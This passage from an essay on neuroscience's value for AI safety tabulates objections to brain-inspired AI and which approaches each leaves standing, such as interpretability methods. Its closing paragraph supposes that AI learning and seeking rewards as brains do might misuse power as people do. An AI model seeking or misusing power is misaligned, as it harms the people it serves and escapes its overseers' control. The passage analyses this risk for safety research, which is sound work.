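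The mismatch hardly affects work that needs no new recordings. People can judge pictures or answer questions about consent this month, and interpretability researchers can already use the double dissociation.

### What each objection leaves standing

A brain can supply AI with a design, training data or methods of inspection, or help people forecast hazards. The objections fall on these very unevenly:

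| Objection | What it damages most | What it leaves standing |
|---|---|---|
| People are not reliably safe | Whole-brain simulations, and designs meant to reproduce human goodness | Single abilities that don't depend on society, such as robust vision |
| Similar activity is weak evidence of a shared mechanism | Designs and goals inferred from benchmark scores | Designs based on experiments that isolate a mechanism, and training data whose effects developers can test directly |
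| Machines have different origins and circumstances | Social drives, and forecasts that assume human restraint | Narrow designs that engineers test in the finished system |
| General methods overtake hand-built ones | Architectures copied from the brain | Ideas about what to reward, and protections that larger models don't acquire by themselves |
| Brain science may raise capability more than safety | Designs for memory, planning and curiosity | Most methods of inspection, and perhaps social drives |
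| Neuroscience moves slowly | Simulations and large collections of recordings | Human judgements, and methods that already exist |

These objections weaken inspection methods least, because those methods don't assume that people are good or that networks resemble brains. The methods still have to be tested, and the microprocessor study showed how easily they can fail. The first objection, that people are not reliably good, makes some forecasts more urgent. If developers build AI that learns and seeks rewards as brains do, evidence that people misuse power is also evidence about what that AI might do. This warning applies even if nobody recommends copying the brain.
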